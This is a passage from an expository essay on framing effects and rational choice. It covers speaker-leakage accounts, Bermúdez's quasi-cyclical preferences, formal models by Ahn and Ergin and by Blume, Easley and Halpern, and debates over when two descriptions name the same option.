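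This offers another way to understand Salant and Rubinstein's employee, who adds a bonus to the value of whichever pension plan is the default. If the employer knows more about pensions than the employee and chose the default with care, the bonus could be a reasonable allowance for the employer's advice. If the employer chose the plan that was cheapest to run, the employee is mistaking the default for advice. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two situations apart. Sher and McKenzie themselves treat implicit advice as one of several factors in default effects.

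### When the listener shouldn't trust the words

A frame leaks the speaker's view, which may be wrong. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "girls are just as good as boys at math". This states the same equality as "boys are just as good as girls at math", but it treats boys as the standard. In their first experiment, 597 adults read a report of equal test scores in one of these wordings and then chose which sex was naturally better at maths. Most participants said the sentences about equality had influenced them, but 29% did not. Among those who did not, 77% chose boys if the report had compared girls to boys, and 35% if it had compared boys to girls. Among the rest, the figures were 51% and 29%.

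The same participants took a separate test in which they had to infer a journalist's beliefs about two fictional groups from the wording of such sentences, or predict the wording from the beliefs. Those who had chosen the group that the report used as the standard scored 80% on average and the others 70%, so responding to the frame went with being slightly better at understanding people. But the report's evidence was that the two sexes had done equally well, so a reader could correctly infer that the writer thinks boys are better at maths and still have no reason to agree. Some readers seem to have noticed the implication and rejected it, because across the two experiments the people who cited the sentences showed a weaker effect only when the sentences invoked a stereotype.

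A speaker may also choose words to mislead. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, had 73 pairs of students play a guessing game. One player, who knew whether the reference point was high or low, chose a frame, and the other had to infer the reference point from it. For the first 16 rounds, both players scored when the guess was right. Speakers chose informative frames, and listeners drew the appropriate inferences. For the next 16 rounds, the speaker scored only when the guess was wrong, and both patterns disappeared. Because the competitive rounds came second, practice or boredom might have contributed. But Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, also found that competition consistently weakened the framing effect, including when different people took part in the cooperative and competitive versions.

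Outside a game, listeners often don't know what the speaker wants. Suppose that half of all speakers talk about cups in the proportions that McKenzie and Nelson found, and that the other half always say "half full" because they want the serving to look generous. A listener who hears "half full" should raise the probability that the cup started empty from 50% to only 59%, not 74%. A listener who hears "half empty" should still think it 85% likely that the cup started full, since only the first group ever says that. A shopper should likewise discount a seller's flattering label but not an unflattering one. A shopper who doesn't discount the flattering label will overrate the goods, even though the label is true.

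Choosers can use these signals too. Signing up as a donor, for example, looks more generous than not opting out. Leong reports five experiments in which people could select the default they would face. When others were watching, they tended to select a default they would have to switch away from if their choice would reflect well on them, and one they could keep if it would reflect badly.

### When nobody chose the words

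If the wording matters only as evidence about the speaker, it should stop mattering once people know the speaker didn't choose it. In the experiments, researchers assign frames at random, so the frame carries no information. Participants usually don't know this, and they reasonably interpret the words as they would in conversation.

If framing effects occur because the speaker's choice of words conveys information, they should disappear when people know the frame was chosen at random. But in Leong's written scenarios, the effect was just as large when participants knew that a computer had picked the frame at random. Ghasemi and colleagues ran six experiments with 1,211 people and found that limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the words only occasionally weakened the effect.

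McKenzie and colleagues offer a possible answer in their discussion of visual illusions, which Tversky and Kahneman had used to make the opposite point. In one drawing, two identical tabletops look different in length because viewers interpret the lines as depth. McKenzie and colleagues cite a patient who lost their sight at three and regained it forty years later. The drawing doesn't fool the patient, but only because they are bad at judging depth in the real world. Similarly, a habit of reading meaning into words may serve people well in general even if it misleads them when a computer picks the words. This defends the habit, but not the answer of someone who knows that the words are random and responds to them anyway.

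### Risky choices

The account fits labels on a single thing much better than it fits the disease problem. There, both programmes come in terms of lives saved or both come in terms of deaths. Even if "saved" does convey optimism, it seems to apply to the sure programme and the gamble alike. The account would need to explain why it should favour the sure one. (Whether "200 people will be saved" means "at least 200" is a separate dispute, about how people understand the sentence itself.)

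In a preliminary study by Sher and McKenzie, participants read a full description of both programmes, with deaths and survivors, stated which they preferred, and then described the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, as did 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If the committee initially thought the speaker equally likely to favour either programme, hearing "200 people will be saved" should raise its estimate that the speaker favours the sure one to about 63%. That is modest evidence, though it might be enough to sway someone close to indifferent. However, most of these speakers described the gamble with a mixture of lives saved and deaths, whatever they preferred, so their wording doesn't match the original problem, where a single frame covers both programmes.

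In another pilot, participants had to persuade someone, using the same frame for both programmes. They were more likely to choose the lives-saved frame when arguing for the sure programme, but Sher and McKenzie thought the task too artificial to settle much. They wrote that "we do not know" whether leakage matters in risky choices. In 2025 McKenzie and colleagues still knew of no study establishing that it does. The argument they gave participants for answering the two versions of the disease problem differently was based on conflicting values instead of leakage.

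McKenzie and colleagues also concede that the paired gambles can reveal a genuine error, though they doubt that such carefully balanced pairs are common outside the laboratory. A listener's uncertainty about the speaker can't excuse the respondents' choice, since they had every number in front of them. It also can't excuse the shopper who knows that the trader changes the beef's label at will. If that shopper still wants the meat more when it is described as lean than when it is described as fatty, any defence of that preference has to rest on what the shopper values.

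## Valuing outcomes under a description

The philosopher Frederic Schick developed a defence of this kind in the 1990s. Theories of rational choice usually explain an action by what a person believes and wants. Schick added a third factor, how the person understands the situation. One of his examples comes from George Orwell, who went to Spain during the civil war to shoot fascists. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers, and didn't shoot. He still believed the man was on the fascist side and still wanted that side to lose. But he now saw the man as a fellow human being, and he didn't want to shoot a fellow human being.

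On Schick's view, Orwell can want to shoot the man under one description and not under another without being wrong about any fact, because he ranks outcomes as he understands them. The example is an imperfect test, since the trousers also showed Orwell that the man was no immediate threat, and that new fact could have changed his mind. A better test needs someone who knows all the facts, has both descriptions in mind, and still values the same outcome differently under each.

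### Agamemnon's preferences

Bermúdez offers such cases in *Frame It Again* and in a later article, which drew 27 published commentaries. He doesn't defend the beef shopper. As Ivanković reports, he accepts that people are irrational if they learn that two beef labels, or the two versions of the disease problem, are equivalent and still don't adjust their preferences. His claim is about harder decisions, and it rests on three hypotheses:

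1. A frame affects a decision by making one feature or value stand out, which changes how the person responds emotionally.
2. People are likely to have conflicting preferences under different frames when a decision has too many sides to reduce to one value. They can't settle the conflict by ignoring all the frames except one, or by fitting them all into a larger frame.
3. Such preferences can be rational when it is rational to have a complex response to a complex situation.

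His main example comes from Aeschylus. King Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy, but the wind has dropped, and a prophet says that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis to bring it back. If x ≻ y means that he prefers x to y, his preferences are:

- Following Artemis's Will ≻ Failing his Ships and People
- Failing his Ships and People ≻ Murdering his Daughter

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same outcome. Let o be that outcome, F₁(o) and F₂(o) the same outcome under the two descriptions, and A the refusal. Then:

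F₁(o) ≻ A ≻ F₂(o)

Bermúdez calls this pattern quasi-cyclical. Someone with truly cyclical preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whatever they take, they would rather have something else. Agamemnon ranks three items, with following Artemis's will at the top and murdering his daughter at the bottom. If we treat the items as separate things, this is an ordinary ranking, which the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would represent.

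Agamemnon's preferences form a cycle only if he must be indifferent between F₁(o) and F₂(o). In that case, he prefers Iphigenia's death to refusing to sacrifice her, and refusing to sacrifice her to her death. Description invariance requires this indifference, so the dispute is about whether someone who knows that two descriptions name one outcome must value it equally under both.

Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to have different preferences under different frames. People always think of outcomes in some particular way when they choose between them. They also need reasons for their preferences, and a reason that is obvious under one frame can be easy to miss under another. The standard theory assumes that the person already knows every option and ranks them all, but in real decisions people have to work out what the options are and what counts for or against them. Someone who does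 this carefully will look at the decision under each relevant frame and may form a different preference under each. These preferences, he says, "inherit the rationality of the process that generated them". An Agamemnon who saw only the goddess's command, and not that obeying it meant killing his daughter, would be consistent, but Bermúdez thinks that this oversight would itself be a failure of rationality.

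He also thinks such preferences are useful. Someone who plans to get up early to exercise may, when the alarm rings, prefer another hour in bed to being fitter later, but prefer having resisted temptation to the hour in bed. "Being fitter later" and "having resisted temptation" describe the same outcome, so the preferences are quasi-cyclical, and the person who gets up acts on the strongest of them. Frames do affect self-control. When Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker asked children to wait for a larger treat, those who thought of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" held out for 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 for those who thought of them as "yummy and chewy".

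Another example is a game in which two people are stuck in a snowdrift. If both dig, each gets 2. If only one digs, the digger gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither digs, both get nothing. A player who thinks only of their own payoff most wants to stay in the car while the other digs. A player who thinks as a member of a team and cares about fairness most wants both to dig. Bermúdez thinks someone can reason from the first view to the second, because fairness already gives them a reason to prefer sharing the work to doing it all. They may then rank "we both dig" above "I stay while you dig", and that above "I dig and so do you".

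### One outcome, several reasons

Several commentators accepted that people see a decision under more than one frame but denied that they have a separate preference under each. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, points out that the people in Bermúdez's examples know that both frames describe one outcome. They can therefore think of the outcome neutrally, which makes it hard to say that their preferences apply only to framed outcomes. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, summarises Fisher's view as being that this knowledge commits them to forming a single all-things-considered preference.

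In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau compares Agamemnon's statements to "I prefer coffee to tea". Someone who says this prefers coffee if all else is equal, and can consistently choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Similarly, Weisel and Zultan (2022) argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes.

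Both of Agamemnon's statements could be true of a person with one consistent ranking. Suppose refusing is worth 0, obeying the goddess is worth 8 and killing his daughter is worth −10. Each statement then holds for one aspect of the sacrifice, since 8 is more than 0 and 0 is more than −10. But the sacrifice as a whole is worth −2, so he should refuse however anyone describes it. If killing his daughter is worth only −6, the total is 2 and he should go ahead. Lau treats the early riser in the same way. The value of having resisted temptation was always part of the outcome, and the person who first preferred to stay in bed had left it out.

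In *Frames and rationality* (2022), his reply to the commentators, Bermúdez denies that people can always do this sum. Dohrn quotes his argument that some reasons belong so closely to a frame that "stepping back from the frame weakens their hold". If Agamemnon steps back far enough to compare 8 with −10, he may no longer feel the horror that made the second number so low. Bermúdez therefore allows that a rational person can have more than one all-things-considered ranking if some of their reasons can't be considered together. He treats preferences as states of mind and doesn't define them by choices, so a preference that a person didn't act on can survive and show up afterwards as regret.

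Dohrn replies that regret doesn't settle the matter. Macbeth, who murders his king to take the throne and then regrets it, may simply have changed his mind, or he may still have a wish that conflicts with what he preferred. Even if some reasons work only within a frame, it follows only that someone who forms a preference neutrally will leave them out. This criticism is fair, but Bermúdez's worry remains, because if leaving the frame means losing sight of a good reason, the neutral preference will be consistent but badly informed.

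### What to do with two preferences

A preference also has to guide action. Dohrn's example is Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, who can give himself up to save a man facing punishment in his place, or stay hidden and go on supporting the town that depends on him. Valjean spends a night considering the choice under different descriptions. Dohrn agrees that this is a rational way to think about it, but if it leaves Valjean with quasi-cyclical preferences, then whichever option he chooses, he will prefer the other under some description. Bermúdez himself makes this objection to cyclical preferences. He suggested to Dohrn that someone in this position may fall short of conscious, deliberate and voluntary action, but that makes it hard to call the action rational.

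Agamemnon could choose the top item in his ranking and follow Artemis's will, which amounts to valuing each act under its most attractive description. If he valued each act under its worst description instead, he would refuse. His preferences favour neither rule. If he adopts one of them, he will do the same thing however the acts are described, so the framing effect disappears.

Macbeth would rather fulfill his duty to King Duncan than murder him, and would rather bravely take the throne than back away. Both preferences compare the same two acts, killing Duncan and not killing him, under different descriptions. The preferences do not form a chain, because he has no preference between an option in one pair and an option in the other.

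Pettigrew, another commentator, interprets Bermúdez as saying that the person acts on whichever frame is most salient at the time. But salience can depend on accidents, such as who spoke last. On this interpretation, Macbeth kills Duncan because Lady Macbeth spoke last. Dohrn adds that if there is a good reason to make one frame salient, that reason settles the decision and the quasi-cyclical preferences play no part in it. Bermúdez does require acceptable frames to be consistent with each other and not to rest on false beliefs or dubious sources. These conditions rule out some frames, although the prophecy in Agamemnon's case meets them only because everyone around him believed in prophets. They can't help him choose between two frames that both meet them.

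Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, agree with Bermúdez that some framing effects are rational, but their explanation doesn't require anyone to have two opposed preferences. They reject completeness, the assumption that for any two options a person must prefer one or find them exactly equal. Suppose someone thinks a mug is worth between $5 and $10 and has no more exact figure in mind. For this person, the mug and $7 are unranked. They prefer neither, and they don't find the two exactly equal, because then they would prefer $7.01 to the mug, and they don't.

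If two options are unranked and nothing else available is better than either, a person can switch between them when the wording changes without choosing badly. But a series of such choices can leave them worse off. Someone who sells a mug for $6 and buys it back for $9 has lost $3, though each trade was acceptable.

Sher and McKenzie distinguish this kind of vagueness from a conflict of values. Sartre described a young man who couldn't decide between looking after his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. He could rank the options by a son's duties or by a citizen's, and he had no higher principle to reconcile the two sets of values. Different wordings may bring one set or the other to mind. Sher and McKenzie also mention a possible third source of unranked options, which Schick called ambiguity.

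On this account, Agamemnon has two partial rankings and no overall preference, which fits Ivanković's suspicion that Bermúdez's examples involve "mere considerations" rather than preferences. The trader who relabels the beef could tell the two accounts apart, because only someone who really has both preferences would pay for both swaps. Literary examples can't show which kind of person is more common. Sher and McKenzie admit that their account is also unfinished, since formal decision theory offers no principles for reconciling conflicting values.

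### Splitting an event into named parts

A theory can let descriptions affect choices and still rule out many patterns of choice. Ahn and Ergin (2007, *Framing Contingencies*) study choices between contracts written as lists, such as a health plan that gives its payment for each kind of treatment. They treat two lists as different objects even if they provide the same payments in the same circumstances. For example, one plan might cover "surgery" while a second covers "laminotomy" (a back operation) and "other surgery", all at the same rate. A customer who had never thought about laminotomies may pay more for the second plan.

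In their model, the person attaches a weight ν(E) to each event E. Given a list π of events that covers every possibility without overlap, the person's probability for an event E on the list is its weight divided by the total weight of the list:

μ_π(E) = ν(E) ÷ Σ ν(F), adding over every event F on π

A contract that pays xᵢ if event Eᵢ happens is worth Σ u(xᵢ) μ_π(Eᵢ), where u(xᵢ) is the person's utility from the payment and μ_π(Eᵢ) is the probability of Eᵢ under the list π. This is ordinary expected utility, except that the probabilities depend on the list. If the weight of an event always equals the sum of the weights of its parts, the probabilities no longer depend on the list.

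Suppose a customer's weights are 10 for surgery, 20 for a hospital stay without surgery, and 70 for neither. When the list splits surgery into two parts, the customer gives them weights of 6 and 9. These total more than 10 because the customer had overlooked some operations.

| Event | Weight | Probability, short list | Probability, long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 | 10% | – |
| Laminotomy | 6 | – | 5.7% |
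| Other surgery | 9 | – | 8.6% |
| Hospital stay without surgery | 20 | 20% | 19.0% |
| Neither | 70 | 70% | 66.7% |

The probability of surgery rises from 10% to 14.3%. If the customer cares only about the average payment, a plan that pays $10,000 for any surgery is worth $1,000 to them under the short list and about $1,429 under the long one.

Ahn and Ergin took the idea from experiments on judgement. Car mechanics' estimates of how likely a fault was in one part of a car depended on whether the question listed that part's components. When business students at Duke University estimated the salaries of Harvard law graduates, their answers depended heavily on how finely the question divided the salary range. The division affected their estimates for their own school's graduates much less. As in the finding about basketball experts, the description had more effect on people who knew less about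 the subject.

In an extreme case, the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert thought the probability of getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin was 2/3, because he listed three events (heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and two tails) and gave them equal weight. If he had split the first event into "heads then heads" and "heads then tails", equal weighting would have given the correct answer, 3/4.

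Under any single list, the person still obeys all the standard axioms, including transitivity. A version of the sure-thing principle also holds across lists. If two contracts pay the same outside some event, the preference between them can't depend on the amount they pay there or on how the list describes those other outcomes. So the relative odds of two events don't change when the list splits a third. In the table, splitting surgery leaves the odds of a hospital stay to "neither" at 2 to 7. If it changed those odds, the model would be wrong about this customer.

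When an analyst can observe choices under every possible list, the model needs another condition, which rules out cycles among simple bets on events that don't overlap. Suppose Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood are the only horses in a race, and someone has these preferences:

- $100 if Cedar or Dogwood wins ≻ $99 if Birch wins
- $99 if Birch wins ≻ $98 if Cedar wins
- $98 if Cedar wins ≻ $97 if Ash or Birch wins

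The third preference looks odd, but the model allows it for someone who, like d'Alembert, gives every named event the same weight. Together, the three preferences imply that 100 × ν(Cedar or Dogwood) is greater than 97 × ν(Ash or Birch). If the same person prefers a bet paying $97 if Ash or Birch wins to one paying $100 if Cedar or Dogwood wins, no set of weights fits their choices, so the model fails.

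Other cycles are allowed. Suppose the customer in the table gives "no surgery" a weight of 90 when it is a single event. They prefer $1,200 for certain to a plan that pays $10,000 for any surgery, which is worth $1,000 to them. They prefer a second plan, which pays $10,000 for a laminotomy and $9,999 for other surgery, to the $1,200, because its description has to list the two kinds of surgery separately, and this makes it worth about $1,428 to them. But they prefer the first plan to the second, because it pays at least as much in every case. Ahn and Ergin prove that adding a ban on all such cycles to the standard axioms would rule out framing effects entirely.

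If the customer has forgotten about laminotomies, a trader can exploit this cycle only once, because the customer will remember them the next time. If the long list works by drawing attention to surgery each time it appears, the trader could exploit the cycle repeatedly. Ahn and Ergin's model describes a limited and predictable kind of inconsistency. They don't claim that the customer is rational, and they grant that treating equivalent descriptions alike has "obvious normative appeal".

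### Acts built from sentences

Ahn and Ergin's lists divide up a set of possible states that the theorist supplies. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start with language instead. The person has some basic actions, such as having surgery, and some tests, which are yes-or-no statements about the world. The person can combine these into acts of the form "if t then a, else b", like lines in a computer program. The person also has a theory, the set of statements they take to be obviously true.

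To see how a framing effect arises, let L be the statement "90 of 100 patients live through surgery" and D the statement "10 of 100 patients die during surgery". A patient compares two acts:

| Act | L and D true | Only L true | Only D true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If L then surgery, else wait | surgery | surgery | wait | wait |
| If D then surgery, else wait | surgery | wait | surgery | wait |

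If the patient's theory implies that L is true exactly when D is, the two middle columns drop out and the acts become identical. If the patient hasn't made the connection, the columns remain and the patient may prefer either act. Blume and colleagues think this explains the lung cancer results.

Their main axiom is cancellation. Take two lists with the same number of acts, and suppose that in every column the person's theory leaves open, the two lists contain the same actions the same number of times. If, for every pair except the last, the person finds the act on the first list at least as good as its counterpart on the second, then they must find the last act on the second list at least as good as its counterpart on the first. When each list has one act, this makes the patient who knows that L and D are equivalent indifferent between the two rows. When one list is a, b, c and the other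 is b, c, a, it gives transitivity. Blume and colleagues prove that a person who satisfies the axioms acts as if maximising expected utility over some set of states and outcomes, which the theorist constructs from the person's preferences. They also allow unranked options, and then use a set of probabilities or utilities instead of one.

Three kinds of behaviour would refute the model:

- a strict preference between two acts that the person's own theory makes equivalent
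- intransitive preferences
- a preference between surgery and radiation, given that t is true, which changes with what the person would get if t were false

The first model is informative only if the analyst finds out separately what the person's theory is, for example by asking whether the two statements mean the same thing. Otherwise the analyst could explain any framing effect by saying that the person hadn't noticed the equivalence. People who reread both versions of the disease problem, accept that they are equivalent and still stand by both answers don't fit the model.

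Blume and colleagues then relax the logic to cover people who can't follow every logical step. Normally "not t" is true in exactly those states where t is false. They also allow states, which philosophers call impossible worlds, where both t and "not t" are true or neither is. A statement and its double negation can then be true in different states, so two logically equivalent sentences can differ in content. This suits someone who can't untangle a complicated insurance clause, but not Agamemnon, who understands that both descriptions apply to the same act.

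Some philosophers of language count a sentence's subject matter as part of its content, along with the states in which it is true. "90 patients live" and "10 patients die" are true in the same states, but the first is about the ninety and the second is about the ten. Someone can know that neither sentence could be true without the other and still think about different people when considering each one. This view allows for valuing the outcome differently under each sentence, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should.

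*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) extends the model of Blume and colleagues by using sentences to describe an act's effects as well as the conditions for doing it. The act do(φ) makes the sentence φ true. To decide whether to raise the minimum wage to $15, for example, a person compares do(minimum wage = $15) with do(true), which changes nothing. The sentence "minimum wage = $15" leaves most things open, including whether employers will cut jobs, so in the model the person imagines the closest state in which φ is true. Which state is closest varies from person to person, and the theorist infers it from each person's preferences.

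Framing effects can also arise when two sentences that seem equivalent to an experimenter lead a person to imagine different states. Someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to leave open the fate of the other 400 might imagine that some of them live too, which "400 people will die" rules out.

The interpretation of do(φ) also limits what people can prefer. If two sentences are true in exactly the same states, the closest state is the same for both, so a person must be indifferent between bringing about one and bringing about the other. A strict preference would refute the model. Agamemnon would refute it if he believed that "Artemis gets her sacrifice" and "I kill my daughter" are true in exactly the same states but still preferred to bring about the first. If closeness is a single ordering of states, someone who knows the present situation must also value "raise the wage to $15 or $20"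 exactly as much as whichever of the two raises they regard as closer.

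## Deciding whether two descriptions name the same option

Agamemnon's preferences are inconsistent if following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same option, but not if they are two. The three views of framing effects differ mainly on this kind of question. Tversky and Kahneman treat the sure programme as one option whatever the wording, so someone whose preference changes with the wording has made an error. Sher and McKenzie agree that it is one option but add that different wordings give a listener different evidence about it. Bermúdez lets preferences attach to an outcome under a description, which has almost the same effect as counting two options. To choose between these views, we need a rule for when two descriptions name the same option.

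### How to make any choices consistent

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying would be cowardly.

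These preferences go round in a circle, so no ranking of the three options fits them. But Maurice's explanation makes some sense. Staying at home is cowardly only when he could have gone climbing, so we can count it as two outcomes and rank four items:

1. staying at home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home, having turned down mountaineering

In each of his three choices, Maurice now takes the higher item.

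The problem is that the same move works for anyone. Filipović's other character, Herb, invests in car companies and cares only about his return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is also on offer. Herb looks confused. But if "Fiat offered next to Renault" and "Fiat offered next to Volkswagen" are different outcomes, he has a consistent ranking, with Fiat next to Renault at the top and Fiat next to Volkswagen at the bottom.

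Any extended choice function can be represented as value maximization if each option x is replaced with a label (x, A, f) that records the set A it came from and the frame f. Labelled options that the person chose get the value 1, and the rest get 0. The person then always takes the most valuable option available, and no two choices can conflict, because each labelled option appears in only one choice problem. This holds even if the choice function was generated at random.

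Description invariance also stops constraining choice once the labels for options include the frame. The equation c(A, f) = c(A, g) applies only if the options in A are the same under both frames, and with these labels they never are. The money pump argument fails too. The shopper who pays 10 cents to get the same beef back now owns "beef, sold and bought back", and may value it more than beef that was never sold. Filipović notes that money-pump arguments help only if we assume that options are the ordinary goods that people exchange.

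Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) explains why moderate Humeans should worry about when two descriptions name the same option. Humeans, following David Hume, believe that no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Standard decision theory is a formal version of the moderate view. If every combination can be made acceptable by redescribing the options, the moderate view rules out nothing.

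Refusing all redescription would be just as bad. Suppose Salant and Rubinstein's matchmaker, choosing from the same set of men A, picks Tom for Anna and Ben for Clara, so that c(A, Anna) = Tom and c(A, Clara) = Ben. These choices have the same form as those of a voter who picks different candidates under different ballot orders. Salant and Rubinstein acknowledge that the example formally fits their framework, but they exclude it by assuming that a frame affects choice only through procedural or psychological factors. Deciding whether Anna and Clara are frames of that kind requires a judgement about marriage, which the notation doesn't include.

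A good rule should therefore count Tom-for-Anna and Tom-for-Clara as different outcomes without excusing Herb's choices. To see how each proposed rule handles a framing effect, suppose that Maurice's choice between home and the mountains also depends on how a friend asks. He goes climbing if the friend says "Are you coming or backing out?", but stays if the friend asks whether he would prefer a quiet weekend at home. We then have to decide whether staying at home is a different option when he has turned down the mountains rather than Rome, and whether "a quiet weekend" is a different option from "backing out".

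### Broome's rule

Broome proposes that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, rationality requires indifference between them. In his theory, the difference must make an outcome better or worse.

If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, staying at home is worse after turning down the mountains than after turning down Rome. Staying at home then counts as two different options, and Maurice's ranking is consistent. Fiat shares don't become a better or worse investment because Volkswagen shares are also on offer, so buying them counts as one option and Herb's preferences are circular.

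The friend's wording seems to be like Herb's case. If refusing is cowardly, it is cowardly however the friend asks, so "a quiet weekend" and "backing out" describe one option and Maurice's reversal is a mistake. Filipović reports that Broome treats a similar case this way. Comparing an outcome with different alternatives may bring different considerations to mind, but Broome counts it as the same outcome because its goodness hasn't changed. By the same reasoning, Agamemnon should be indifferent between his two descriptions, since they only bring different features of one act to mind.

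The rule needs an account of which facts make an outcome better. Filipović, building on an earlier remark by Bermúdez, changes the story so that Maurice would spend his weekend at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit them. To decide whether staying home with this feeling is a different outcome from staying home without it, we need to know whether the feeling makes the outcome worse. That seems to depend on whether Maurice can reasonably let the feeling matter, which is what we were trying to find out.

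If feeling silly counts as a difference between options, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat when he could have bought a Volkswagen doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings about a rejected alternative. If it doesn't count, Maurice may ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. Broome holds that the transitivity of goodness is a matter of logic. Filipović replies that logic normally governs what people should believe, and it isn't clear why it should also govern what they choose.

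These are difficulties for borderline cases, but every account of good reasons has such cases, and the rule still gives clear answers about Herb and the matchmaker. Broome accepts the more serious drawback. He holds that the requirement to be consistent has content only if some individual preferences are irrational, so the moderate Humean's position is unstable.

### Dreier's imagined choices

James Dreier tries to give consistency some content without ruling on which preferences are reasonable. Filipović explains Dreier's proposal using Maurice. If Maurice's ranking of the four items is transitive, he must rank staying at home after turning down Rome above mountaineering. Nobody can offer him this choice, because once mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down. Dreier calls such a preference non-practical.

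Maurice can still imagine the choice and ask himself whether he would rather stay at home than climb if there were nothing cowardly about it. If he would, his preferences are consistent. If he would still rather climb, they are intransitive even after we split the outcome. Redescribing the options therefore commits Maurice to further preferences, which he may not have.

Filipović grants that people can often know such preferences. Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory offers a precedent, since it includes acts that lead to the same outcome whatever happens, though people can rarely choose such acts. An experimenter can even let people act on some of these preferences. Leong's participants could select the default they would face, so they were in effect choosing between reaching a result by acting and reaching the same result by doing nothing.

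Under Dreier's test, Maurice's response to his friend is consistent if he prefers "a quiet weekend" to "backing out" when he considers both descriptions together. Agamemnon passes because he openly ranks following Artemis's will above murdering his daughter. The shopper fails because they pay to swap beef for chicken under one label and back again under the other, while admitting that the labels make no difference.

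Unfortunately, Herb passes too. He can sincerely say that he prefers Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen, and supply every other preference that transitivity requires. Filipović objects that Herb's investing is just as circular with these extra preferences, and that anyone with a circular pattern could supply them too. Economists also face a practical problem, because they want to learn about preferences from choices. By definition, a person can't act on a non-practical preference, so an economist would have to ask Maurice about his and believe the answer.

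Filipović finds a similar weakness in Mamou's proposal to describe each outcome from the start with every detail relevant to the chooser. This stops people from inventing distinctions afterwards to excuse their choices. But the alternatives on offer really do matter to Herb, so his description would include them from the start.

Filipović derives a dilemma from these cases. If the chooser's own interests decide which outcomes are different, the same interests both split the outcomes and rank them, so the ranking can hardly be inconsistent. If something else decides, we need a theory of what is worth caring about, and rationality is more than consistency. He suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity in some domains but not in others. The requirement could then apply to Herb, who only wants a return on his money, but not to Maurice. This keeps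 Maurice's preferences reasonable without redescribing the outcomes, but we still need a way to tell which domains require transitivity.

### What the chooser accepts

Kahneman and Tversky's version of invariance applies only to descriptions that the chooser recognises as equivalent, so it lets the chooser decide whether two descriptions name the same option. If Maurice hears both of his friend's questions and agrees that they amount to the same thing, he has one option and should make up his mind. If he denies that staying at home after turning down Rome is equivalent to staying at home after turning down the mountains, the principle does not apply to him. The matchmaker would make the same denial about Anna and Clara, and would obviously be right.

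Herb would deny it as well, and the test relies only on the chooser's word. The test also depends on what it means to recognise that two descriptions are equivalent. Agamemnon accepts that the same person kills the same girl under both descriptions, but not that both give him the same reasons. He violates invariance if equivalence means that the same things happen, but not if it means that there is no difference worth caring about. Someone who wants to fault Agamemnon needs the first meaning, but Agamemnon rejects the standard in that form, so it is no longer his own.

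Reflection gives mixed results among ordinary people too. It settled people's choices in the paired gambles, but those who reread the disease problem still felt drawn to both answers. Anyone who applies the reflection test to them has to judge when they have thought for long enough, and whether their wish for consistency should outweigh the two preferences it conflicts with.

### The delegation test

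Bernheim and Rangel decide whether a feature is part of an option by asking whether it stays the same when someone else makes the choice. Suppose a planner has to give a person either a red car or a green one. Colour is part of the option because red means the same thing whoever chooses, so the planner can sensibly ask which car the person would choose. Other features concern the act of choosing and change when the chooser changes. If they were part of the option, the planner would face an entirely new set of options, and the person's own choices would be no guide to them.

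Their example is the time of choice. Suppose, for instance, that a diner picks fruit when ordering Friday's dessert on Thursday, but picks cake when ordering on Friday. We could remove the conflict by treating "cake chosen by the diner on Thursday" and "cake chosen by the diner on Friday" as different options. But if a host orders for the diner, the option becomes "cake chosen by the host on Friday", and the diner has never made a choice about that.

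We could also leave the chooser out of the description and write "cake chosen on Friday". The host would then have to pick fruit when ordering on Thursday and cake when ordering on Friday. Bernheim and Rangel point out that no existing work on time inconsistency adopts this standard, because choosing on a given day means something different for the planner than for the individual. In the example, only the diner feels tempted on Friday.

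Bernheim and Rangel therefore keep cake and fruit as the options, treat the day as an ancillary condition and accept that the diner's choices conflict. Some people would trust Thursday's choice because the diner made it away from temptation, while others would trust Friday's because they think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle this, and their framework lets an analyst keep both choices.

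The delegation test handles the matchmaker well, since Anna is the same person whoever arranges the marriage. It also makes the friend's wording an ancillary condition, because someone who decides for Maurice doesn't need to ask him the question. But if someone else sends Maurice home for the weekend, he hasn't turned anything down, so he hasn't been a coward. The test therefore has the surprising result that turning down the mountains is part of choosing. Staying at home is the same option whether or not he turned them down, and Maurice's choices do conflict.

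This answer makes sense for the test, which is meant to let a planner learn from what people choose. It is a poor guide to whether Maurice is rational, because he has to make the choice himself and may reasonably care about what he turns down.

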